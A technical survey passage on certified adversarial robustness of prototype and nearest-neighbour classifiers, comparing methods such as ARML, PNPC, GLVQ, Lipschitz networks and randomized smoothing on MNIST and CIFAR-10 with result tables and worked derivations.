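For an input at (0, 0), a right-class prototype at (2, 1) and a wrong-class prototype at (−1, 3), the squared Euclidean distances from the input are 5 and 10. The prototypes are 3.61 apart, and the radius, which is the input's distance to the bisector, is 0.69. If M ignores the first coordinate, the squared distances become 1 and 9, and the radius is (9 − 1)/4 = 2, almost three times as large. Multiplying M by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so a learning algorithm can't increase the radius just by stretching the whole space.

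*Provably Robust Metric Learning* presents a method called ARML that maximizes this quantity for nearest-neighbour rules. It starts with Euclidean distance and repeats two steps:

1. For each training point, pick one of its ten nearest neighbours from the same class and one of its ten nearest from other classes, at random.
2. Compute the point's distance to the bisector between these two neighbours, and change M to increase the average of these distances.

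A training point never counts as its own neighbour, since otherwise 1-NN would label every training point correctly under any distance. Writing M as GᵀG and learning G ensures that no squared distance is negative. The random choice of neighbours saves time, but the resulting distances are not certificates. The paper computes exact radii with the quadratic programs described earlier for the final evaluation of 1-NN.

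The experiments compare ARML with Euclidean distance and four established methods for learning a distance, none of which takes adversaries into account. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) maximizes a smooth version of nearest-neighbour accuracy. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) tries to keep points of other classes at a distance from each point's same-class neighbours. The other two are information-theoretic metric learning (ITML) and local Fisher discriminant analysis (LFDA). These are the results for 1-NN on 1,000 MNIST test images:

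| Distance | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, ℓ2 size 0.5 | ℓ2 size 1 | ℓ2 size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 96.7% | 88.8% | 72.6% | 47.9% |
| NCA | 97.5% | 86.0% | 54.8% | 16.1% |
| LMNN | 96.8% | 35.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| ITML | 92.7% | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0% |
| LFDA | 84.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ARML | 97.6% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

On all six datasets, ARML had the highest robust accuracy at every radius tested, except for two ties with Euclidean distance at the largest radii on one dataset. On Splice, which has 60 features, clean accuracy rose from 68% with Euclidean distance to 87% with ARML, and robust accuracy at radius 0.3 rose from 20.0% to 47.4%. But on Pendigits, a set of handwritten digits with 16 features, robust accuracy rose by less than one percentage point at every radius.

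The evidence is weaker when 11 neighbours vote, because exact radii are not available. At perturbation size 1.5 on MNIST, ARML's robust accuracy is between the certified 46.3% and the 89.1% measured under an attack. For Euclidean distance, the range is 38.2% to 84.5%. Both bounds favour ARML, but the ranges overlap too much to prove that it is more robust.

### A large margin in the wrong units

LMNN was designed to produce large margins, but a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1 is enough to change almost any of its MNIST predictions. The radii are exact, so this is not due to a loose bound. It happens because LMNN's margins are large in its learned distance, while the perturbation is measured in pixel space.

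GMLVQ, the version of GLVQ that learns a matrix Q, has the same weakness. Its standard training rescales Q after each step so that the squared entries add up to 1. For 784 pixels, this condition holds if Q shrinks every direction by a factor of 28, and a half-gap of 0.1 in the learned distance then guarantees a Euclidean radius of 2.8. The condition also holds if Q keeps one direction at full length and reduces all the others to zero. The same half-gap then guarantees a radius of only 0.1, because an adversary can put the whole change into the remaining direction.

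Saralajew and colleagues (2019) observed that GMLVQ tends to collapse directions in this way unless something prevents it. This can improve accuracy by removing variation irrelevant to the label, but it may leave the classifier very sensitive to the remaining directions. They suggested penalizing the collapse, but their penalty was numerically unstable, and they couldn't train a suitable MNIST model with it.

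GTLVQ also ignores some directions but can't stretch the others, so its half-gap remains a valid Euclidean radius. ARML doesn't limit M this way. During training, it measures the radius in the same pixel units as the adversary's changes, so stretching a direction is penalized whenever it brings the boundary closer in those units.

A certificate in the learned distance still holds for changes measured in that distance. Saralajew and colleagues expect GMLVQ and LMNN to be robust to such changes, but tests with ordinary ℓp attacks don't show whether they are. The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on whether the learned distance describes the changes an adversary can make.

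### Distances that vary from place to place

If a feature separates two classes in one region but is noise in another, no single matrix suits the whole space. Touza (2026, *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*) gives each input x its own matrix M(x) and uses it to measure the distances from x to all the training points. M(x) varies smoothly with x, as a blend of a few learned settings anchored at different places.

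Moving the input now also changes how its distances are measured. Suppose an input at (0, 0) uses ordinary Euclidean distance and has a right-class point at (2, 0) and a wrong-class point at (0, 3). If the matrix at (0, 0.1) doubles horizontal distances, an input moved there is about 4 units from the right-class point and 2.9 from the wrong-class point. The label changes after a move of 0.1, although half the difference between the original distances was 0.5. The quadratic terms also no longer cancel, so the boundaries are generally curved and the bisector formula doesn't apply.

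Touza proves that a move δ changes the distance to any training point by at most κ‖δ‖₂, where

κ = √Λ + Lρ/√c.

Λ and c are upper and lower limits on how much any of the matrices can stretch a squared distance, L is the fastest rate at which the matrix can change as the input moves, and ρ is the radius of a ball containing all the inputs. The first term covers the move itself with the matrix held fixed, and the second covers the switch to the new matrix. The usual argument then shows that the 1-NN label is safe as long as

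‖δ‖₂ < (d⁻ − d⁺)/(2κ).

For k-NN, Touza replaces the gap between the classes with the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th nearest distances. This guarantees that the set of neighbours stays the same, which is stricter than necessary because the vote can have the same result even if some neighbours change. In dense data these two distances are often almost equal, which makes the guaranteed radius tiny.

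With the paper's default settings, the guarantee is very weak even for 1-NN. The lower limit c is 0.01, which multiplies the second term of κ by ten, and substituting the other defaults into Touza's formula for L gives a κ of at least 1,200. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1 in the learned distance then certifies a move of at most about 0.0004. This κ allows for the most extreme matrices the method could learn, so a constant computed from the matrices it did learn could be much smaller.

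The training objective includes a term, meant to improve robustness, that penalizes inputs for which (d⁻ − d⁺)/(d⁻ + d⁺), the GLVQ ratio with its sign reversed, is below 0.2. Touza tested the method on thirteen datasets by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature, which is a milder test than an adversarial attack. Average accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for Euclidean distance. In a test on eleven of the datasets, the robustness term raised accuracy under noise only slightly, from 81.2% to 81.7%. Touza attributes the poor result to another part of the objective, which favours distances under which a single neighbour dominates. In most runs the method therefore selected k = 1, the setting most sensitive to noise.

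## How do they compare with certified neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

In a 2022 comparison, Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier, PNPC, certified more MNIST images against ℓ2 changes than any network with a deterministic guarantee. Against ℓ∞ changes, however, the best networks certified many more MNIST images than the best prototype classifier. On CIFAR-10, the best networks certified more images under both norms, and their ℓ2 lead has grown since.

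### ℓ2 changes on MNIST

Voráček and Hein used radii that were already standard in papers on certified networks. The table gives percentages of the MNIST test set. For each deterministic network, the 1.58 column gives a range from the percentage certified to the percentage that survived an attack. The top three classifiers have exact radii, so the column gives a single number for each.

| Classifier | Clean | Certified at 1.5 | Robust at 1.58 | Certified at 2 |
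|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| GLVQ | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1-NN | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| GloRo network | 97.0 | – | 62.8 to 81.9 | – |
| Orthogonal convolutions | 98.1 | – | 61.0 to 75.5 | – |
| Local Lipschitz bounds | 96.3 | – | 55.8 to 78.2 | – |
| BCP | 92.4 | – | 47.9 to 64.7 | – |
| CAP | 88.1 | – | 44.5 to 67.9 | – |
| Randomized smoothing, noise 0.5 | 98.7 | 81.8 | – | 0 |
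| Randomized smoothing, noise 1 | 93.7 | 62.7 | – | 44.9 |

CAP encloses all the outputs that an allowed change could produce in a convex region, then checks that the whole region has the right label. The other four deterministic networks rely on Lipschitz constants. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the rule behind such certificates. A network computes one score per class and picks the highest. If its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is L, the label is safe within a radius of

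(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

This is the half-gap argument with scores in place of distances. The divisor is √2 × L instead of 2 because L limits the change in the whole list of scores.

Every ordinary network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, but it is usually too large to be useful for certification. Brau and colleagues plot the score gap around one CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary network, the gap falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

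Finding a good value for L is also difficult. The simplest upper bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, but this can be too high because the layers may not all stretch the same input change by their maximum amounts. *LipKernel* (2024) gives a two-layer example where this product is almost 2, while a method that tracks directions through the layers gives a bound of 1. The tighter bound nearly doubles every certified radius without changing the network.

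This looseness matters when comparing the PNPC with networks. The GloRo network's true robust accuracy at 1.58 is between 62.8% and 81.9%, so it may be harder to fool than the PNPC, at 73.0%. The same is true of the networks with orthogonal convolutions and local Lipschitz bounds. The PNPC has higher certified accuracy than these three networks, but its true robust accuracy may be lower. Only BCP and CAP are certainly less robust than the PNPC, since attacks brought both below 73.0%.

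The fast lower bound certifies 67%, still four percentage points more than the best deterministic network, so that lead doesn't depend on the slow exact computation.

Unequal tuning could also have favoured the PNPC. The network with orthogonal convolutions was designed for CIFAR, so Voráček and Hein had to adapt it to MNIST. They padded the digits with a black border to 32 by 32 pixels, which they acknowledge probably isn't the best method. They tried 20 combinations of depth and one training parameter, and certified accuracy ranged from 57.2% to 61.0%. For each combination, they reported the highest value reached after any training epoch, which, if anything, overstates the network's accuracy. Further tuning of those two settings would be unlikely to close the 12-percentage-point gap with the PNPC, though a network designed for MNIST might.

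### Why smoothing wins at 1.5 and certifies nothing at 2

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise to each of many copies of the input and returns the label the original classifier gives most often. Moving the input slightly hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the returned label if that label won by a large margin.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. In the worst case, where all the other votes go to a single rival, the certified ℓ2 radius is

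σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. It is 0 at p = 50%, 3 at 99.87% and 4 at 99.997%. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.5 therefore requires 99.87% of the vote. Digits remain easy to recognize under this much noise, and 81.8% of the test images meet the requirement.

A radius of 2 requires a p of 99.997%, which is hard to prove because nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample. Suppose it draws 100,000 noisy copies, all of them get the same label, and we accept a 0.1% risk of error. We can then conclude only that p is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 1.91. That is below 2 even with a unanimous vote, which would explain the zero in the table. Reaching 2 would take about 218,000 copies, all with the same label.

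Doubling the noise removes this ceiling, because with σ = 1 a radius of 2 requires only 97.7% of the vote. But it also makes the digits harder to read, so clean accuracy falls to 93.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1.5 falls from 81.8% to 62.7%.

The PNPC covers every radius with a single model, and at radius 2 it certifies 11 percentage points more than the better of the two smoothed classifiers. That gap may depend on the noise levels compared. With σ = 0.6, the same 100,000 votes could certify a radius of up to 2.29, and the digits would be much clearer than at σ = 1. An intermediate noise level might therefore do better at radius 2 than either of the two in the table.

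The smoothed classifier's certificates also carry a small chance of error, whereas the proof for a prototype classifier involves no chance. At a 0.1% risk for each image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The smoothed classifier's predictions also come from sampling.

Stability training with noise, another noise-based method, came closer to the PNPC at 1.58 than any deterministic network did. Saralajew and colleagues list it at 98.9% clean and 69.0% certified accuracy, but the 2022 table leaves it out.

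### Does the ℓ2 lead on MNIST still stand?

Certified networks have improved since 2022. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) train a network to enlarge its own certified radii, much as the PNPC does. For each rival class, they divide the score gap by a Lipschitz constant for that pair of scores. They report better results on MNIST than earlier certified networks, but they don't compare their method with prototype classifiers.

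The largest recent advances have been on colour photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) tests its networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. Neither paper repeats the 2022 comparison, so it is unclear whether the PNPC still leads at 1.58. It led the GloRo network by 10 percentage points. The certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 12 points since 2021, and a similar rise on MNIST would be enough to overtake the PNPC.

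### ℓ∞ changes on MNIST

The next table covers ℓ∞ changes, and its prototype classifiers use ℓ∞ distance. The figures for robust trees come from Saralajew and colleagues, and the rest come from Voráček and Hein.

| Classifier | Clean | Certified at 0.3 | Certified at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 94.7 | 78.7 | 65.6 |
| GLVQ | 96.3 | 80.8 | 61.3 |
| ℓ∞-distance neurons | 98.6 | 93.1 | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.2 | 93.0 | 87.4 |
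| Robust trees | 97.3 | 87.5 | – |
| ReLU stability training | 97.3 | 80.7 | – |
| CAP | 87.4 | 56.9 | – |

At 0.3, the two best networks certify about 12 percentage points more than GLVQ and 14 more than the PNPC. AutoAttack and the certificates together leave almost no images undecided for either prototype classifier, so loose bounds can't explain the difference.

Part of the reason may be that most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A network can undo many changes of 0.3 by rounding each pixel in its first layer. A rule that takes a single distance in pixel space has no earlier step in which to do this rounding.

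One of the winning networks is also built from distance calculations. Each ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its inputs and a stored list of weights, plus a constant. Moving the input by r changes every output of the first layer by at most r, and the same is then true of every later layer. Half the gap between the final scores is therefore a certified radius, just as it is for prototypes. With one layer and no constants, the network would measure the distance to one prototype per class. Extra layers allow far more complicated decision boundaries while keeping the same certificate.

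### One model against three norms

A Euclidean prototype classifier does better when the adversary can choose among norms. Croce and Hein's test sets the perturbation limits at 1 for ℓ1, 0.3 for ℓ2 and 0.1 for ℓ∞. Their network, MMR-Universal, was built to handle several norms, while the PNPC had no special training for them. The table shows the certified accuracy on MNIST that Voráček and Hein report.

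| Classifier | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| GLVQ | 95.8 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| 1-NN | 96.9 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| MMR-Universal | 97.0 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 79.2 |

For the prototype classifiers, the last two columns are the same because images that survive the ℓ∞ changes also survive the others. MMR-Universal is slightly better under ℓ∞, but its ℓ1 certificate lowers its combined result. It certifies 79.2% of images under ℓ1, while 93.6% survive an ℓ1 attack.

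Most of that gap could come from the certificate rather than the network. MMR-Universal's true robust accuracy against all three norms is between 79.2% and 87.6%. The PNPC's exact 85.8% falls within that range, so the PNPC has the better guarantee, but the network may be just as robust. 1-NN, which needs no training, comes within a percentage point of the network's certified 79.2%.

On CIFAR-10, with limits of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, the network scores 35.4% and GLVQ 35.2%. The PNPC is lower, at 32.7%, because it does worse than GLVQ under ℓ∞.

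Voráček and Hein give the PNPC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 size 0.1 as 43.9% in one table and 41.9% in another. The first figure is probably right, because the second table's values for the PNPC, GLVQ and 1-NN all match the first table's values for the larger size of 36/255. This doesn't affect the result for all three norms together, which equals the ℓ∞ figure even at the larger ℓ2 size and can't exceed it.

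### ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10

The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14. The next table combines figures from Voráček and Hein, Saralajew and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues. The sizes for 1-NN and the PNPC are the number of stored points times the 3,072 colour values in each image.

| Classifier | Year | Stored values or parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
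| 1-NN | – | 154 million | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| GLVQ | 2020 | 3.9 million | 48.6 | 41.5 |
| GTLVQ | 2020 | 3.1 million | 59.5 | 44.0 |
| PNPC | 2022 | 25 million | 49.2 | 41.9 |
| CAP | 2018 | 4.2 million | 61.2 | 52.0 |
| Local Lipschitz bounds | 2021 | – | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| Cayley layers | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 |
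| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 2026 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |

In 2021, networks already led the PNPC by about 19 percentage points. Size doesn't explain this lead, since the network with Cayley layers has slightly fewer parameters than the PNPC. Five years later, the lead was 31 points for networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 40 points for the one also trained on artificial images. The 31-point lead is the fairer comparison, because the prototype classifiers had no extra data.

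Hu and colleagues got much of their improvement by making it practical to train larger networks. A layer that multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix preserves distances, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and the product of the constants of any number of such layers is also 1. Earlier methods rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every training step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead updates the matrices by small rotations, which keep them orthogonal except for small numerical errors, and corrects those errors after each pass through the data.

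At three times the radius, 108/255, the 256-million-parameter network certifies 43.3% of the images, more than the PNPC does at 36/255. With generated images, the largest network certifies 55.8% at that radius, higher than the PNPC's accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes instead of ten, a network with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% at 36/255.

Randomized smoothing was ahead of the prototype classifiers from the start. The 2019 paper that introduced its modern form reached about 73% at a radius of 36/255, a value Saralajew and colleagues read off a figure. Judging by the results Hu and colleagues collected, deterministic networks without extra data matched this only in 2026. At the larger radius of 0.25, a 2021 version of smoothing certified 67.9%, compared with 37.9% for GLVQ and 36.4% for the PNPC. As of October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained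 Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best methods against ℓ2 changes.

### ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10

The usual ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 allows every colour value to change by up to 8/255. No method did well on this test in the 2020 comparison by Saralajew and colleagues.

| Classifier | Clean | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
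| GLVQ with ℓ∞ distance | 40.7 | 20.4 |
| ReLU stability training | 40.5 | 20.3 |
| CAP | 28.7 | 21.8 |
| Robust trees | 41.5 | 25.3 |
| Interval bound propagation | 49.5 | 32.0 |

GLVQ was about as good as two of the three networks, and had much higher clean accuracy than CAP. Its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so its true robust accuracy is practically 20.4%. The best network was 12 points ahead. These figures are several years old, and newer networks may well do better.

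Smoothing can also certify ℓ∞ robustness if its ℓ2 radius is converted to an ℓ∞ radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes the results as state of the art. For a CIFAR-10 image, the conversion divides the radius by the square root of 3,072, or about 55. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about twelve times the usual 36/255.

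### What a certificate costs

Saralajew and colleagues argue that prototype classifiers make up for lower accuracy with speed. They count how many times the classifier must run to certify one CIFAR-10 image. GLVQ needs one run, stability training with noise needs 100, CAP needs at least 3,073, and randomized smoothing needs 100,100. Smoothing took 15 seconds to certify one image, and GLVQ could certify all 10,000 test images in that time.

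Counting runs underestimates GLVQ's advantage, because each of its runs also takes less computation. GLVQ uses each stored value once per image. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions, so it can do far more arithmetic with the same number of parameters.

Prototype classifiers don't have this advantage over Lipschitz networks. As Brau and colleagues emphasize, Lipschitz networks also certify an image in one run, because the certificate needs only the two highest scores and a constant computed in advance. The newest ones are much larger than the prototype classifiers, though, so each run takes more computation.

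The PNPC's best results also require more computation than the half-gap, the quickest prototype certificate to compute. At a radius of 1.58 on MNIST, the half-gap would certify fewer images for the PNPC than any of the networks can certify, while exact radii take about half a second per image. The fast pairwise bound is the best compromise and the fairest comparison with a Lipschitz network.

### Can one trust the programs?

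Robustness certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but programs compute them with rounded numbers. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who wrote a certifier for GloRo networks with a machine-checked proof of correctness and found serious flaws in the original program. In one demonstration, the original program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though many of them had adversarial examples within that distance. A flawed program can therefore produce a convincing certified figure, though this doesn't show that the 62.8% in the first table is wrong.

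The power method, which estimates how much a layer can stretch its input, is a common source of error. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also point out that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic in training, so whether its constant is valid depends on the whole calculation.

Computing certificates for prototype classifiers involves fewer steps that can go wrong than for neural networks, since it requires only distances and, for exact radii, solving a small optimization problem. However, Voráček and Hein's printed formula for ℓ∞ distance can certify too large a radius when two prototypes share a coordinate.

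### The 2019 comparison with an ordinary network

An earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues favours 1-NN even more strongly. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1 on MNIST, the error they could not rule out was 27.06% for 1-NN and 100% for a network with two convolutional layers, meaning the verification method couldn't prove the network safe on any image.

Most of this difference comes from the choice of network for the comparison. It had ordinary training, and the verification method gives useful bounds mainly for networks trained to satisfy it. An attack raised the network's error to 81.68%, so the network was fragile, but the certificate covered none of the 18% of images that it still classified correctly. MMR-Universal, which uses robust training, has a certified error of 12.4% at the same perturbation size, less than half that of 1-NN.

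On Fashion-MNIST, the certified error was 78.25% for 1-NN and 100% for the network, but the network's error under attack was 81.85%, only slightly higher than that of 1-NN. The network was also much more accurate on unaltered images, with an error of 9.36% compared with 23.47% for 1-NN. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they expect it to have poor accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

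### Why pixel distance fails on photographs

The prototype classifiers' main weakness on CIFAR-10 is low clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, the PNPC certifies 85% of the images it classifies correctly, almost the same share as the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, at 86%. But it classifies only 49.2% of all images correctly, and its certified accuracy can't be higher than that.

The same 1-NN rule labels 96.9% of MNIST images correctly but only 35.7% of CIFAR-10 images. MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and white on black, so two images of the same digit usually overlap in many pixels. Two CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs may differ in position, pose, lighting and background. Pixel distance adds up all these differences, and those unrelated to the class can easily outweigh the rest.

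Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 throughout, for example, leaves its content unchanged but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, which is 39 times the usual certified radius. A small shift can move an image with a fine pattern even further. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white vertical stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The shifted image is 55.4 from the original, the largest distance possible between two images. A plain grey image is only 27.7 from the original, so a nearest-neighbour rule would treat it as the better match.

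Adding prototypes seems to help little. On CIFAR-10, the PNPC has 8,000 prototypes and GLVQ has 1,280, but their clean accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. Changing the distance helped more. GTLVQ, with a single 100-dimensional subspace per class, reached 59.5% clean accuracy with fewer parameters than GLVQ. Its certified accuracy of 44.0% is the highest of the pixel-based prototype classifiers at this radius, and may be an underestimate because it comes from the half-gap.

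But a subspace captures only linear changes in pixel values, and two photographs of frogs rarely differ so simply. For CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein therefore kept the nearest-prototype rule but replaced pixel distance with a distance computed by a neural network.

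## Does the certificate survive when distances are measured on learned features?

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a nearest-prototype rule can compare features instead of pixels. The earlier proofs still hold in feature space, so if an image's features have a half-gap of 1.2, no move shorter than 1.2 in that space changes the label. But an adversary changes pixels, and a network may turn a pixel change of size 0.01 into a feature change of size 5. A radius in feature space therefore gives a guarantee about pixels only if there is a limit on how much the network can enlarge a pixel change.

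### From a feature radius to a pixel radius

Suppose the network φ has Lipschitz constant L, so a pixel change δ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖. Suppose also that the label doesn't change for any feature move shorter than ε. If ‖δ‖ is less than ε/L, the features move by less than ε, so the label stays the same. The certified radius in pixels is therefore ε/L, which is 0.4 when ε = 1.2 and L = 3.

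ε can be the half-gap, the pairwise bound or the exact radius in feature space. The proof needs a limit on stretching only near the image being classified, so one can choose a ball of radius R around the image, find a constant L that limits the stretching inside it, and certify the smaller of R and ε/L. Rescaling the features does not change ε/L, because dividing them all by ten divides both ε and L by ten.

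Even if ε is exact, ε/L may be well below the exact pixel radius. Take a network that triples the first of two pixel values and leaves the second unchanged, so that L = 3. If the nearest feature boundary is 1.2 away along the first feature, a pixel change of 0.4 reaches it. If it is 1.2 away along the second, reaching it takes a pixel change of 1.2, but the certified radius is still 0.4. Brau and colleagues describe the same underestimate for two-class networks with L = 1. The score equals the distance to the boundary only if it changes by one unit for each unit moved towards the boundary, and the certificate is too small wherever the score changes more slowly.

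### Penalizing stretched pairs

In April 2026, Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, proved this rule, which they call "somewhat trivial", and proposed a cheap way to train networks that stretch less. For each training image x, they add Gaussian noise to get a neighbour y. They then penalize the network if the features of x and y are too far apart. In the extended paper that Khan and colleagues (the same two researchers and Lukas Gehring) published later that year, the penalty is

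max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²),

where L is now a target that the designer chooses. This takes one extra pass through the network, whereas adversarial training has to search for a damaging change to every image.

The April paper compared a linear final layer with GLVQ, each with and without the penalty, under a single-step attack. It used L = 1 and reported robustness only as curves, on which GLVQ with the penalty did best. The extended paper added two stronger attacks and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a wide margin. It trained the network with a linear layer, froze the network, and then fitted the SVM and the GLVQ prototypes on the same features. GLVQ had one prototype per class. Each prototype is an image that passes through the network like any other, so people can still look at it.

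The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Two of the attacks limit the ℓ∞ size of the change to the image. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. The third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. The table shows the results for GLVQ with a target L of 0.032.

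| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without penalty | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Clean accuracy with penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Average ℓ2 change needed without penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Average ℓ2 change needed with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Sampled pairs stretched beyond the target | 25% | 95% | 55% |
| Average stretch of sampled pairs | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.041 |

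The gain is clearest on MNIST. Under PGD with changes of up to 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three classifiers without the penalty fell to almost zero. Under the single-step attack of the same size, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 81%, so changing only the attack raised its accuracy by about 28 percentage points.

The results on photographs are mixed. GLVQ with the penalty did best on CIFAR-10 under both ℓ∞ attacks, but the third attack found equally small changes with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty did best under PGD. The composition rule doesn't explain why GLVQ usually beats the SVM, since both have wide margins on the same features. One possible reason is that the ℓ∞ attacks maximized a different loss for GLVQ than for the other two classifiers, and may have been less effective with that loss. Khan and colleagues ran each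 attack with a single random start and left AutoAttack for future work.

The extended paper also reports a mistake in preliminary experiments with L = 1. The attack tried to increase a loss that included the Lipschitz penalty, which made the models look much more robust than they were. The April paper also used L = 1, but the extended paper doesn't say whether the mistake affected the published curves. The extended paper does find that the penalty is almost inactive for targets above about 0.7, because ordinary training already keeps random stretches below that. This makes it doubtful that the penalty caused the gains reported in April.

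### Why sampling cannot certify

A certificate requires a limit on how much the network stretches distances in every direction around the test image. The penalty checks only one random direction at a time around training images, and the trained networks often violate even this weaker constraint. Multiplying the penalty's weight by ten reduces the violation rate to 4% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on Imagenette, but accuracy on Imagenette falls to 31%.

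Random changes also tend to miss the directions an adversary would choose. The MNIST network turns 784 pixels into 16 features. Where it behaves almost linearly, at most 16 perpendicular directions of pixel change can affect those features. On average, a random change has only 16/784, or 1/49, of its squared length in these directions, so the largest stretch must be at least seven times the typical random one. The measured average is 0.028, which puts the largest stretch at about 0.2 or more, roughly six times the target of 0.032. Dividing a half-gap by the target could then give six times the radius that the composition rule allows.

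Khan and colleagues therefore describe all their robustness results, including the 52.9%, as empirical.

### Voting among neighbours in feature space

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, replaced a network's final layer with a vote among the 75 training images whose features were closest. The exact methods for k-NN don't apply to this system. Voronoi cells in feature space still have flat boundaries, but the matching regions of pixel space can be curved and fragmented, so finding the smallest pixel change that reaches one is no longer a convex problem. With 75 votes, there would be too many cells to search even without a network.

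They therefore measured robustness with attacks, and reported that their networks took larger changes to fool, on average, than the best earlier defences. But for one network, a second attack that used only the predicted labels found much smaller changes than the first. They concluded that the first attack had probably overestimated the network's robustness because it lacked useful gradients. On CIFAR-10, voting made an adversarially trained network harder to fool, but an ordinary one slightly easier to fool.

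### Networks with a built-in limit

The nearest-prototype rule does not increase the network's Lipschitz constant. If each class's score is minus the distance to the nearest example of that class, moving the rule's input by one unit changes each score by at most one. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves this for ℓ∞, but it holds for any norm. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the class scores therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so only the network's constant needs to be bounded.

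Sitawarin and Wagner built a certified classifier of this kind in the same 2019 paper. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and designed the compressing half so that no layer could increase Euclidean distances. They also added a training term that pushed the compressed features of different classes apart. They applied 1-NN to the output of each layer and certified MNIST test images with the half-gap, which is a radius in pixel space because L = 1.

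| 1-NN applied to | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 size 0.5 | Certified at ℓ2 size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.8% | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.2% | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Compressed features | 97.5% | 26.7% | 0.01% |

The deepest features raised clean accuracy by less than one percentage point but cut the certified share at 0.5 by two-thirds. Sitawarin and Wagner explain that the layers never increase distances and often shrink them, which narrows the gap between the classes.

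With L = 1, the feature distance between two images is never larger than their pixel distance. The half-gap on features is therefore at most half the pixel distance to some training image of another class. To improve on pixels, a network has to bring images of the same class together while keeping different classes apart. Layers that preserve every distance avoid the loss in the table, but on their own they can't improve 1-NN, because every image keeps the same nearest neighbour.

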